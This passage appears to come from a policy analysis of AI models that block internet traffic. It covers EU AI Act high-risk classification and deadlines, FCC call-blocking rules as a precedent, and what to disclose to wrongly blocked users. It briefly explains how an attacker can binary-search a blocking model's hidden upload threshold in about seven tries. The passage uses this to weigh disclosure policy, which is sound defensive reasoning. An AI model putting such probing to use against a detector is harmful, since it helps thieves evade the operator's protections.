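The water plant's connection is hard to classify because the model could block an engineer who is logging in to correct a dangerous dose of chlorine. The recital suggests that a pure cybersecurity tool isn't a safety component, but the new definition suggests that a tool whose failure endangers health is one. The closest example in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is a system that monitors an electricity grid's networks for attacks. The Commission places it outside the high-risk category. However, that system only alerts staff and operates independently of the grid's control equipment, while a model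 that can cut off a control connection does neither.

If engineers can phone the plant when the model blocks their traffic, it is easier to argue that the model's failure doesn't endanger anyone. Without that backup, it would be prudent to treat the model as high-risk.

A model is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws and needs an independent safety assessment. A traffic filter in a home router would rarely qualify. The 2026 amendment excludes products that need the assessment only because of risks that don't affect health and safety, such as radio interference.

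The duties for systems listed in Annex III, including those for critical infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027, and the duties for products apply from 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Routine retraining on newer traffic probably isn't a significant design change, but replacing a decision tree with a neural network might be.

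The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that meet quality criteria, keep technical documentation and monitor their systems after sale. These duties don't give users whose traffic is wrongly blocked a right to appeal. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but it excludes systems used in critical infrastructure. Blocked users in Europe will therefore have to rely mainly on the Open Internet Regulation and whatever the operator offers voluntarily.

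### What phone companies do about blocked calls

American phone carriers faced a similar problem when they began using software to block unwanted calls. In 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, protected carriers from liability if they used "reasonable analytics" to identify such calls and let customers opt out. Carriers that blocked calls had to publish a contact point for complaints, handle complaints free of charge, and promptly stop blocking a caller once they found a complaint justified. They could not block emergency calls to 911. The FCC also required carriers to return a code so that callers could learn that their call had been blocked. The FCC has revised these rules several times, so they are more useful here as a model than as a guide to current law.

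The contact point would transfer easily to internet traffic. It also serves the people who need it, because a wrongly blocked caller is often another company's customer, as the archive is in this case.

Opt-outs are harder to offer for flood protection than for call blocking. Someone who opts out of call blocking mostly gets more unwanted calls, but an internet customer who opts out of flood protection may let in traffic that fills a line shared with neighbours. Opt-outs make more sense for narrow rules, as in Vytogianni and Dekker's second example, where a provider closes ports used for managing network equipment and reopens them for business customers who ask.

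The protection for 911 calls has no direct equivalent on the internet, because urgent traffic does not all go to one address. A telemedicine call may look like any other video call, so the operator's list of protected services will miss some urgent traffic.

The return code works only in some cases. A web proxy can show an error page with a reference number, but an internet provider can't insert such a page into an encrypted connection. During a flood with forged source addresses, replying to every blocked packet would send unwanted traffic to the real owners of those addresses.

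### How much to tell a blocked user

A reason that helps the clinic can also help a thief, but operators have several options between full disclosure and silence:

| What the operator discloses | What an honest user can do with it | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Guess, or call the help desk | That the connection failed |
| The existence of a block and a reference number | Appeal | That the failure was deliberate |
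| A general reason, such as "large upload to a new server" | Explain that the archive has moved | Which behaviour to change |
| The time, size and destination of the upload | Check them against the backup log | Little more, if the attacker sent it |
| The score, threshold and effect of each feature | Little more | How to stay just below the limit |

Staying silent about blocks protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can experiment. Suppose the model blocks uploads over a fixed size to new servers, and the limit is between 0 and 8 gigabytes. An attacker who tests the middle of the remaining range each time could find the limit to within 0.1 gigabytes in seven attempts. Secrecy still has some value, since each attempt gives staff another chance to notice, but it also makes wrong blocks harder to correct.

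For most blocks, it is probably best to send every affected customer a general reason and let them see the details of their own traffic after they sign in. Someone without an account, such as the archive company, could get a reference number at first and a reason after proving who they are. The operator can keep the score and threshold private, but should give them to a regulator who asks for a justification. In a disputed case, an outside reviewer could also see them.

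Some blocks need a different approach to notice. If the clinic's computer really is infected, the operator should quickly phone and explain, because the malware would stay in place if the clinic didn't know about it. If the traffic comes from a flood with forged addresses, the operator may be able to notify only the customer under attack. If staff suspect that the account holder is the thief, they can briefly withhold the reason for the block, provided someone approves the delay and records when it ends.

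When the operator rejects an appeal, it should explain which team is responsible and what evidence would change the decision. It should also give customers of European internet providers the national regulator's contact details, because a complaint can lead the regulator to examine whether the block was justified.
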